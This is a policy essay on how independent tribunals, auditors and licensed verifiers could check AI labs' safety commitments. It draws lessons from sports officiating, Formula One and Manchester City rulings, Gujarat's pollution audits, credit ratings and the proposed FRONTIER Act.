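Only a party to a credit default swap on the standard terms, or a clearing house with an interest in one, can put a question to a Determinations Committee. Under a similar rule, an AI tribunal would be open only to labs and perhaps their customers, and neither group bears most of the risk. The people a dangerous model might hurt have signed no agreement and may never hear that a lab broke its commitments.

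After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations. Over 200 companies eventually joined. They promised to help make their suppliers' factories safe, and the unions could take them to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases in 2016, and both ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

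The Accord shows that companies will let representatives of the people at risk enforce a safety promise. But the companies agreed only after a disaster, and unions already existed to represent the workers. Nobody represents everyone an engineered virus might kill, so a lab's contract would have to list who can file a complaint.

| Complainant | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab | Understands the technology and can pay for a case | May file to delay a competitor, or keep quiet to avoid retaliation |
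| Employee | Knows what happened | Risks dismissal, and needs protection and perhaps anonymity |
| Evaluator | Has seen some of the records | May lose future access, and needs an exception to its confidentiality agreement |
| Watchdog | Has no commercial interest in the result | Usually has only public evidence and little money |
| Any member of the public | Leaves nobody out | Could swamp the panel with weak complaints |

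Opening the process to the first four groups is a reasonable start. Watchdogs and evaluators would file often enough to learn how the panel works, which would reduce the labs' advantage. Members of the public could take their evidence to a watchdog, though some complaints would never reach the panel.

The panel would still need a way to refuse weak cases without letting the industry choose which cases it hears. At present, at least one voting member of a Determinations Committee must agree to take up a question, or at least two if the person asking wants to stay anonymous. The draft rules Linklaters prepared would drop this requirement for certain questions about widely traded borrowers. An AI panel could likewise accept any complaint about one of a lab's most capable models if the complaint names a promise, an act and some evidence. An officer independent of the labs could screen other complaints.

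A complainant who wins also needs a court willing to enforce the award. American federal courts hear only parties who have suffered a concrete harm, and a watchdog may have suffered none. State courts can be more flexible, which is one reason the contract should name the court in advance.

### Making the rulings public

Many arbitrations are private, and the parties can keep the award secret. Even under the Bangladesh Accord, the public never learned which brands the unions had accused. Colvin could do the employment study only because a California law requires arbitration providers to disclose the employer, the arbitrator and the result in such cases, though not the employee's name. In an AI dispute, secrecy would defeat much of the purpose, because the public would not know whether to trust the lab, and other labs would not learn what their own promises required.

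An AI panel should publish its reasons as well as its decision. Lawyers in the Ardagh case showed the outside reviewers several earlier committee decisions, but the reviewers found the information on each so "skeletal" that they would not rely on it. The committees now propose to publish fuller reasons, but their draft leaves out dissents unless the voting members agree unanimously to include them. An AI panel should follow the outside reviewers, whose published reasons must cover any dissent. A dissent would be especially useful in a decision about a threshold, because it could show other labs how close the case was.

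Publication would make hearings slower and more expensive, because someone would have to remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) faces a milder version of this problem. In April it was discussing whether committees could use confidential debt documents under non-disclosure agreements, and whether all the members or only their lawyers should read them. An AI panel could issue a short public ruling and a longer confidential one, but outsiders would have to trust that the two matched.

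Labs might also settle to avoid a published ruling. A lab could pay the complainant without adding the missing safeguard, so any settlement should also be public and state what the lab will change. Labs would probably mind most that the attorney general or shareholders could use a public finding of breach as a starting point for their own cases. A lab may therefore refuse to sign unless the government, its customers or the other labs give it a reason to.

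## Sports officiating as a model

Labs may see little reason to accept an outsider's rulings. Sports clubs accept them, even when a ruling loses them a title, because a club that refuses cannot play. Most of these rulings come from officials who belong to neither team and often judge the contest during play. Sport splits the judging into three jobs and usually gives each to different people.

| Job in sport | Usual speed | Equivalent when a lab releases a model |
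|---|---|---|
| An official rules during play | Seconds | Before release, someone decides on the available evidence whether the framework allows this model out with these safeguards |
| A reviewer corrects a ruling | Seconds or minutes | Someone else looks again at one part of that decision, such as a test result or the reading of a phrase |
| A tribunal judges rule-breaking off the field | Months or years | Outsiders find out whether the lab broke a commitment or hid evidence, and set a penalty |

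When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its own Safety Advisory Group acted as referee, and nobody reviewed its decision. The only recourse left was a court case by California's attorney general.

Separating the jobs also limits what each ruling settles. A referee's decision to award a goal does not clear the scorer's club of hiding wages from the league. Similarly, permission to release a model should not protect a lab that is later found to have withheld test results.

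### Baseball's strike zone

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through an imaginary box over home plate, and a ball if it missed. The batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls. Until 2026, nobody in the major leagues could appeal these calls.

MLB (2025), the top North American baseball league, announced rules for the 2026 season that let the pitcher, catcher or batter challenge a call by immediately tapping their cap or helmet. Nobody else may help them decide. Twelve cameras track the pitch, and the process takes about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

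The official strike zone is now a flat rectangle 17 inches wide. Its top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%, so for a six-foot batter it runs from about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle, and once a player challenges a call, the umpire's opinion no longer counts. Defector's *What Is a Strike* gives the camera system's margin of error as about a sixth of an inch, but the system still confirms or overturns calls on pitches within that margin.

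Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 season and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of theirs, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Umpires get a far smaller share of all calls wrong, because players challenge only about four calls a game and pick the ones they doubt.

Letting a team keep a challenge when it succeeds rewards good judgment. A team that starts with two challenges and wins each with probability p can expect to make 2 / (1 − p) challenges before it runs out, if enough doubtful calls arise. That is 2.5 challenges for a team that is right 20% of the time and 10 for one that is right 80% of the time. An AI tribunal could give each recognised watchdog two challenges a year on the same terms. This would discourage weak complaints without letting the labs choose which ones the tribunal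 hears.

A baseball league can accept the bad calls that remain after a team has used up its challenges. But ignoring strong evidence about a biological-weapons threshold would be foolish, even if the watchdog that found it has used up its own challenges by losing two earlier cases. An independent officer should be able to take up such a case.

The league could have let the cameras call every pitch. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in an internal poll of players and staff in Triple-A, the highest minor league, 54% preferred challenges to umpires' calls, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% wanted full automation. Labs may likewise accept a check on disputed decisions more readily than an outside body that makes every decision.

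### Football's clear errors

In football, a video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens and checks every goal, penalty decision and straight red card without waiting for a team to complain. The VAR may step in only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident, and the referee on the pitch still makes the final decision.

Spitz, Wagemans, Memmert and colleagues (2020), in *Video assistant referees (VAR)*, examined 2,195 matches in 13 countries. The VARs made 9,732 checks, between four and five a match, and half took 22 seconds or less. Only 795 checks led to a formal review. Spitz and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 92.1% for the referees' initial decisions to 98.3% after the VAR intervened, so errors fell by nearly four-fifths. For a foul, however, "correct" can only mean that experts who studied the incident agreed with the decision.

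Restricting what a reviewer may look at leaves known mistakes in place. Adomonline's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup* reports that an expert panel found 17 wrong dismissals for a second yellow card over two Premier League seasons. VARs had no power to correct any of them. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* lets them do so when the second yellow card is "clearly incorrect". But VARs still cannot step in when a referee fails to show a second yellow card, and the panel counted seven such cases in 2025–26.

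Football's reviewers can therefore overturn a wrong dismissal but cannot send off a player the referee should have dismissed. If an AI tribunal had the same gap, a lab could contest a finding that its model had crossed a threshold, but nobody could contest a finding that it had not. Missed crossings are usually the more dangerous mistake, so a review must cover both kinds of finding.

Football also defers to the referee because the referee is neutral and saw the incident up close. A lab that clears its own model has seen the evidence up close but is not neutral. A reviewer should therefore be able to overrule the lab without first finding a clear error. The case for deference would be stronger if an independent evaluator had made the first decision.

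A review also has to finish before the decision becomes irreversible. IFAB allows a VAR to correct a wrongly awarded corner kick only if this does not delay the restart. For a lab, the equivalent of the restart is releasing a model. The lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a review of a minor safeguard could finish a few days after launch. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so the review has to finish before release.

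### Is a capability threshold a strike or a foul?

The strike zone became measurable only recently. Baseball's rulebook still puts the top of the zone halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and the bottom at the hollow beneath the kneecap. Umpires disagreed about where those points were. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading website Umpire Scorecards, explains that there was "no ground truth" to compare their calls with, and describes the challenge system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is".

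Agreeing on that definition took years, long after the cameras could locate a ball. The league tried several shapes, including three-dimensional ones, according to SuperTalk, and it lowered the automated zone after players found it taller than they expected. In AARP's *How MLB Robot Umpires Work*, a baseball official calls the strike zone "probably the hardest question" of the trials.

Football has no exact definition for most fouls. Whether a tackle is careless depends on its speed, its timing and what the player could reasonably have done instead, and nobody has found a formula that matches what referees mean by "careless". More cameras give a better view of the tackle, but the referee still has to judge whether it was careless.

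Anthropic's biological threshold uses the phrase "significantly help", so applying it takes judgment, like calling a foul. xAI's 50% limit on lying in a named test is measurable, like a strike zone. Most capability thresholds are closer to Anthropic's. Labs could make them measurable by fixing the tasks, computing budget, scoring and pass mark, as baseball did by defining the strike zone as percentages of the batter's height.

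A clear limit on a model's test scores would make compliance much easier to judge, but it would not work as well as a clear definition of a strike does in baseball. The rules of baseball define what a strike is, so any pitch that meets the definition is a strike. Whether a model helps people build weapons doesn't depend on how the limit is defined, so a dangerous model could score below it. Someone would have to keep checking that the limit still matched the danger.

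Baseball also stopped relying on the heights that teams listed for their own players. Independent testers now measure the players, and according to Defector, batters across the league turned out to be shorter than listed. A benchmark score that determines whether a lab may release a model deserves at least as much checking.

### How pressure affects neutral officials

Football referees decide how much time to add at the end of a match to make up for stoppages. In *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (2005), Luis Garicano, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Canice Prendergast studied 750 matches from two seasons of Spain's top division. In close matches, referees added almost two minutes more when the home team was a goal behind than when it was a goal ahead, even after the economists allowed for stoppages such as substitutions and cards. They found no such bias in matches that were not close. The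 bias grew with the size of the crowd, and it was stronger after the league began awarding three points for a win instead of two.

The shouting crowd was the only obvious reason for the referees to favor the home team. An embedded evaluator ruling on a borderline model would face similar pressure, which is another reason to leave the ruling to someone who works elsewhere. Investors and angry members of the public could still put pressure on that person.

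Monitoring can reduce bias. Christopher Parsons, Johan Sulaeman, Michael Yates and Daniel Hamermesh analysed more than 3.5 million baseball pitches from 2004 to 2008 for *Strike Three* (2011). Umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers whose race or ethnicity differed from their own. The gap averaged less than one percentage point, and it largely vanished in the third or so of ballparks where the league used cameras to grade umpires. The same umpires worked in both kinds of ballpark, so differences between umpires are unlikely to explain the result.

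The gap also shrank in front of large crowds, which is hard to reconcile with the Spanish result. Officials may be more careful when the audience wants accurate calls and less fair when it wants one side to win. This favours having an AI tribunal publish its rulings and reasons for experts to examine, rather than hold live hearings in front of each side's supporters.

Publicity may be enough to reduce bias without new penalties. In May 2007, newspapers reported a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers, which found that referees in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, favoured players of their own race when calling fouls. *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2018), by Devin Pope, Price and Wolfers, compared the seasons before and after that coverage and found that the bias had continued after the original study's data ended, but disappeared after the coverage. League officials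 told the economists that they had not changed the referees' training or incentives in response. However, a betting scandal involving an NBA referee broke two months after the coverage and may also have made referees more careful.

An AI tribunal could not rely on studies like these to catch its biases. Parsons and colleagues needed millions of calls to find a gap of less than one percentage point. If a tribunal issued 40 rulings and labs won half of them, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way. A moderate bias towards labs could go unnoticed for decades, so the tribunal would have to prevent it through its choice of judges and procedures.

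### Red Bull's accounts

Many disputes about labs concern conduct that nobody outside the lab could see, and sports bodies leave disputes of that kind to investigators and tribunals. In 2021 Formula One introduced a limit on each team's annual spending. The FIA, which governs the sport, wrote one set of accounting rules for all ten teams and set up an office to check their accounts.

In October 2022 the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the £118 million spending limit by £1.864 million, or 1.6%. The team had wrongly excluded or adjusted 13 items, including catering. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been £432,652, or 0.37%, if Red Bull had applied a tax credit correctly. Even a limit set in pounds left plenty of room for dispute, but accountants could settle these disputes using a common rulebook.

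Red Bull could accept a settlement or have its case heard by a panel of independent judges. It settled, giving up its right to appeal and accepting a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its permitted aerodynamic testing for a year. The FIA published the amounts, the kinds of error and its view that the team had not acted dishonestly.

Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title ten months before the settlement, and he kept it. Some rivals thought the penalty too light. Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, so the penalty did not stop it from dominating, though nobody can tell how the team would have done with its full testing allowance.

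Labs could borrow the FIA's settlement procedure for breaches they admit, such as a report completed late. The FIA's rules had classed any overspend below 5% as minor before anyone saw the accounts. An AI tribunal would also have to decide in advance which breaches a lab may settle, or settlements would become an easy way to close serious cases.

### Manchester City, judged twice

European football limits clubs' losses, so a club that wants to spend more has to earn more. An owner can get around the limit by paying money into the club and recording it as sponsorship income. In February 2020 UEFA, the sport's European governing body, found that Manchester City had broken its financial rules, banned the club from European competitions for two seasons and fined it €30 million.

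City appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal in Switzerland, where three arbitrators lifted the ban after a three-day hearing. The court announced in *Manchester City FC did not disguise equity funding as sponsorship contributions* (2020) that most of the alleged breaches were "either not established or time-barred". The arbitrators still fined the club €10 million for obstructing UEFA's investigation.

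The arbitrators' reasons, as China Daily (2020) reported them, show how deadlines can affect a case. UEFA's own rules barred charges more than five years old. City had not supplied the original emails behind the leaked documents, and UEFA had not pursued them before the hearing. The arbitrators found this understandable because UEFA had to choose between looking for more evidence and getting a ruling before the next season.

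The Premier League, England's top football division, brought its own case against Manchester City. According to the league's *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City* (2026), an independent commission found the club guilty of every charge about its finances and most of the charges about obstructing the investigation. The league says the commission found that City had used sham contracts to inflate its revenue and reduce its costs by more than £900 million over nine seasons.

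| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | The league opens its investigation |
| February 2023 | The league charges City with more than 100 breaches |
| September to December 2024 | Three commissioners hear the case over 42 days |
| 18 September 2026 | Date of the commission's decision |
| 29 September 2026 | The league announces the findings and publishes a redacted version |
| 1 October 2026 | City appeals |
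| 6 December 2026 | The league publishes the full decision |

City denies wrongdoing. The club argues that the 958-page ruling contains serious errors and that newly public evidence shows its owner did not fund the sponsorships (Reuters, *Man City claim full ruling backs club's position*, 2026). A three-member appeal board will hear the case soon, and the league expects a decision in the new year. The commission has not yet set a penalty. *Setting Sail* (Figueiredo, 2026) explains that if City loses the appeal, it can still go to arbitration, but only on narrow grounds such as bad faith or a "perverse interpretation of the law".

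The two panels reached opposite conclusions about whether City had disguised its owner's money. They applied different rulebooks to different evidence, so neither decision proves the other wrong, and the appeal may change the second result. But the commission had far more evidence. The Premier League Disciplinary Commission's *Full decision of independent Commission regarding MCFC* (2026) describes a search of many millions of documents, mostly at the club's expense, and about 7,000 pages of transcripts. Because the charges were so serious, the commissioners required "strong, cogent evidence" for each, and they found it for all but one.

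They also took 21 months after the hearing to decide, and called the delay regrettable. City won five league titles between the start of the investigation and the hearing. A lab under investigation for that long would have replaced the disputed model many times. A tribunal this thorough is useful for establishing whether a lab deceived people, but someone else has to decide in the meantime whether a model may stay in use.

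City's obstruction matters for AI because both tribunals treated it as an offence in itself. Under Premier League rules, clubs must cooperate with the league and show it "utmost good faith", and the commission found that City had broken that duty. *The Manchester City decision shows the costs of an aggressive litigation strategy* (2026), from the legal blog The Empty City, argues that withholding cooperation and presenting dishonest evidence also put the club at a disadvantage on the main charges. A lab that signs up to a tribunal should accept a similar duty. The tribunal could then penalise a lab for hiding records even if it cannot decide without them whether a model crossed a threshold.

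### The court that the Olympic movement built

The Court of Arbitration for Sport had to become more independent before other courts would fully trust it. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) founded it in 1984, paid for it, could change its statutes and had considerable influence over who sat on it.

Elmar Gundel, a German rider whom the equestrian federation had punished over a doped horse, challenged the independence of the Court of Arbitration for Sport before Switzerland's highest court. In 1993 the Swiss judges upheld the ruling against him because the IOC was not a party to the case. But they warned that the arbitration court's ties to the IOC could be a serious problem if the IOC were a party.

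Sports bodies responded in 1994 by creating a separate council to run the court, pay for it and choose its list of arbitrators. The IOC, the international sports federations and the national Olympic committees each appointed four of the council's 20 members. Those 12 chose four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 then chose the last four from people independent of the bodies that had appointed the others. In 2003, two Russian skiers challenged the court's independence in a case against the IOC, and the Swiss judges accepted that the court was now independent enough.

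The reform left sports bodies with 12 of the 20 seats and a decisive say in who filled the rest. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein objected to this at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2018 the judges decided by five votes to two that the sports court was independent and impartial enough, but they also found that it should have given Pechstein a public hearing. In August 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled that national courts in the EU must be able to check the sports court's awards against the EU's fundamental rules.

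An AI tribunal set up and paid for by the labs would start in much the same position as the sports court in 1984. A separate council would help, but if the labs filled most of its seats and their appointees chose the rest, complainants could fairly raise Pechstein's objection. Outsiders should therefore appoint some of the council's members directly.

The Premier League has gone further in that neither the league nor the accused club picks the judges. Its disciplinary commissions come from a panel whose chair, currently the retired appeal judge Sir Gary Hickinbottom, appoints the members and, as the Premier League explains, selects who hears each case.

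### Labs can refuse to play

A football team needs opponents and a league to play in. Senegal's players walked off during the 2026 Africa Cup of Nations final in protest at a penalty, then returned after 16 minutes and beat Morocco 1–0. In March, African football's governing body treated the protest as a forfeit and overturned the result, as Football365's *More VAR, fewer tactical timeouts and advert breaks among law changes* reported. Senegal appealed to another body within the sport.

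An AI lab that rejects a ruling can keep selling its models, whereas a sports team needs opponents who are willing to play it. Even if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI expelled the lab, it could keep all its customers. Governments and large companies could change this by buying only from labs that accept a tribunal's rulings. Cloud providers could set the same condition for labs that rent their computers, although several of these providers also invest in labs or compete with them.

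Even leagues can lose authority over members that leave. The Premier League tried to charge Leicester City with overspending, but an appeal board ruled in 2024 that the league had no jurisdiction because the club was no longer a member on the date its accounts closed. The Premier League reported that arbitrators later thought this reading was wrong, but not so perverse that they could overturn it. A lab that left an oversight scheme could escape in the same way unless its agreement kept it answerable for its conduct as a member.

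Players and clubs also work under common rules that no single competitor controls. Six team owners, four players and an umpire sat on the committee that approved baseball's challenge system. A referee for AI labs would have to apply different rules to each lab, and any lab could change its rules while it was being judged under them. A ruling on what "meaningful" help means in OpenAI's framework would not settle what "significantly help" means in Anthropic's. Officiating would work much better if the labs first agreed on wording for a few thresholds, starting with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

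Labs work in private, and this is the hardest difference to remove. Thousands of people see a disputed pitch, and a dozen cameras record it. City's contracts were as hidden as a lab's training logs, and judging them took nearly eight years. Labs could make part of their work easier to check by filing each test plan with the reviewer before running the test, and by sending the raw results automatically as they came in. A reviewer could then rule on a missed deadline or a failed test within days. Someone would still have to read the emails and question the people who wrote them to learn whether staff had trained a model to pass those particular tests, or whether executives had kept quiet about a worrying result.

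## Appointing and paying the people who decide

AI labs, unlike Manchester City, mostly choose the outsiders who examine them. An evaluator who wants another contract or an adjudicator who wants another term has a reason to please whoever can grant it.

| Who chooses | Whom it pays to please | Likely effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | The lab | Lenient or vague |
| The lab, from a government-licensed list | The lab, as far as the licensing office allows | Just strict enough to keep the licence |
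| A regulator | The officials who make the next appointment | In line with the government's current attitude to the lab |
| A random draw | Nobody, though a lab can still offer bribes or jobs | Less biased, but the draw may pick someone with the wrong expertise |
| An insurer | The insurer | Strict about anything that could lead to a claim, and indifferent to other promises |

Suppose renewing a contract would bring a verifier $3 million in profit, and reporting a breach cuts the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. An honest report then costs the verifier 0.4 × $3 million, or $1.2 million, in expected profit. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $24 million to outweigh that cost, and few verifiers could pay that much. If repeat tests raise the chance of discovery to 20%, a penalty above $6 million is enough. If the lab doesn't choose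 the verifier, an honest report no longer carries the $1.2 million cost.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay inspectors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and many of them hired and paid a private firm to carry out the audit. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports.

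Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants normally paid about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to do most audits properly.
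- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings at the same plants showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that had not hired it, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

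Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly on plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A lab that expects no consequences would have much less reason to respond to an honest report.

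The researchers introduced the rules together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depend on one another because, for example, without repeat readings an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent numbers. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds impact evaluations and supported the study.

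### Ratings that issuers paid for

Credit ratings show what can happen when those being judged pay the judges. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these opinions, but in the early 1970s the main American agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the debt. An issuer could then ask several agencies what rating they would probably give and hire the most generous.

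Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The accounting scholars John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it, and that its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's once issuers paid.

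The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the crash of 2008, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models and a housing crash explain some of those downgrades, so the figure does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer more direct evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found that their ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

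In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings up front, but issuers still chose the agency. Two years later the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex securities. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea. The SEC never adopted it, so nobody knows whether Gujarat's remedy would have worked for credit ratings.

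### What carries over when few people are qualified

The market for AI evaluation looks more like the market for credit ratings than the audit market in Gujarat. A few rating agencies served a few large banks, and it took years to find out whether a triple-A rating was right. In theory, a small market should encourage honesty, because everyone notices a bad report. Duflo and colleagues accept that argument but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

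Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only three organisations can examine a training run, a lab can guess which one it will get and stay on good terms with all of them. Random assignment would still keep the lab from dismissing an evaluator after a bad report, which is probably its greatest benefit. Assignments should also last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work in which an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A lab's training and monitoring systems take at least as long to learn.

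Repeat checks would work well for AI labs when a second team can measure the same thing again. That team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a saved copy of the model, or take a fresh sample of logs to see whether a safeguard was running. But repeat checks are poorly suited to judgments such as whether a model would "significantly help" someone build a weapon, because two honest experts may disagree. An accuracy bonus on such questions would reward the first evaluator for guessing what the second will write. The bonus should therefore apply only to measurements, and the adjudicator should handle disagreements over judgment.

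### A licensed market: the FRONTIER Act

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators, and every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find the best methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a related design in which licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), check developers against a public standard. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, while a California bill, SB 813, failed this year, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI.

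The main federal version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It provides for two kinds of outside examiner.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the lab follow its framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards adequate? |
| Labs covered, by their last 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
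| Who licenses the examiner | Nobody, though it must have demonstrated competence | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who selects it | The lab | The lab, from those with a licence |
| Who pays | The lab, which may not tie payment to the result | Not stated, but presumably the lab that retains it |
| Reports | Yearly | At least every six months |

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would go first to the compliance auditor, the examiner that deals most directly with whether a lab kept its promises. Unlike an IVO, this auditor needs no licence. An IVO also has to state whether the lab conformed to its framework, but only the largest labs need an IVO. Neither examiner's finding is binding, so the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, would have to take the lab to court, where a judge paid by the government would decide.

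In early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, showed the bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill from the summer's committee work had reached the House floor. No vote on the FRONTIER Act has become public since. If it passed, it would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws that clause targets.

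LawAI's main objection is that labs would typically select and pay their own verifiers, as issuers did with rating agencies. Fathom replies that the bill holds every verifier to one public standard and lets the government revoke the licence of any that does poor work. The bill partly supports this reply. It requires verifiers to send each report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab cannot hide it from the government. A verifier can also lose its licence if models it verified turn out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

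But Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, and false reports were common anyway. The threat of being struck off deters false reports only if someone checks them. The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but doesn't require one. Congress could fix this by requiring a second IVO, not chosen by the lab, to recheck a random share of findings. The Under Secretary might still hesitate to revoke a licence if only three organisations held one.

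The bill also shields licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A small evaluator might refuse the work without some protection, since one court judgment could bankrupt it. But under this rule, the only penalty a careless IVO risks is losing its licence.

Another objection is that too few experts exist to staff such a market. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, answer that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and large audit firms already have much of the expertise, and that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent work. Guaranteed demand would probably attract people over several years, but it would not supply enough of them in the first year, when a lab could choose from a very short list.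 Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he also has a stake in the design.

### Letting insurers choose

LawAI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a lab loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire demanding evaluators and charge careless labs more. In another post, LawAI points to car insurers, which have offered safety training and tracked customers' driving because fewer crashes mean fewer claims.

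Insurers may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers cannot see how their customers run AI systems or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls. Freedman and Hadfield reply that independent verification would give insurers the information they lack. That is plausible, but insurance would then depend on verifiers, and somebody would still have to appoint them. The insurer could do so, which would at least take the choice away from the lab.

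Policy limits give insurers too little reason to pay for safety checks, even when they know the risk precisely. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost the public $100 billion. A check that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves the public an expected $100 million a year but saves the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer will pay no more than that for the check. Trout (2024) proposes replacing private insurers with a compulsory government programme that charges developers according to their risk. A government can cover far larger losses, though Trout notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Officials would have to decide how much to charge each lab, and labs would lobby them over it.

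After a loss, an insurer should not decide whether the lab broke its commitments. If the policy excludes harm from broken commitments, the insurer saves money whenever it finds that the lab broke one. Before a release, having money at risk gives the insurer a useful incentive to look for problems. The insurer could still tell an adjudicator what its inspectors found.

### Starting with government examiners

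Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that wants mandatory federal standards, published a blueprint in August 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that would phase in private verifiers. At first, the government would do all the examining. Once a regulator certifies that enough qualified verifiers exist for a given risk, each lab would also hire one for that risk. In the last phase, the lab would choose one verifier and the government would assign another.

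The pairing is useful because both verifiers examine the same lab. A large difference between their reports leads to a review and possibly another examination. If the verifiers that labs choose keep reporting fewer problems than the assigned ones, the regulator has evidence of bias, though it would need many pairs to be confident.

ARI would send all fees through a fund that the regulator runs, rotate examiners, and cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one lab. With so few labs, the cap is much easier to apply if the work is split by subject. Suppose the cap is 25%, all fees are equal, and verifiers have no other income. Each verifier then needs at least four labs as clients. If six labs hired one verifier each, the market could support only one verifier. If each lab instead hired two verifiers for each of the five kinds of risk in the blueprint, there would be 6 × 5 ×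 2 = 60 contracts, enough for 15 verifiers with four labs each.

The government may struggle to hire examiners, as the turnover at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation suggests. ARI proposes dedicated funding and the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. It expects the government to have the competence for the work but not enough capacity for its volume. That is optimistic about hiring, but private verifiers would also have to recruit from the same small group of people.

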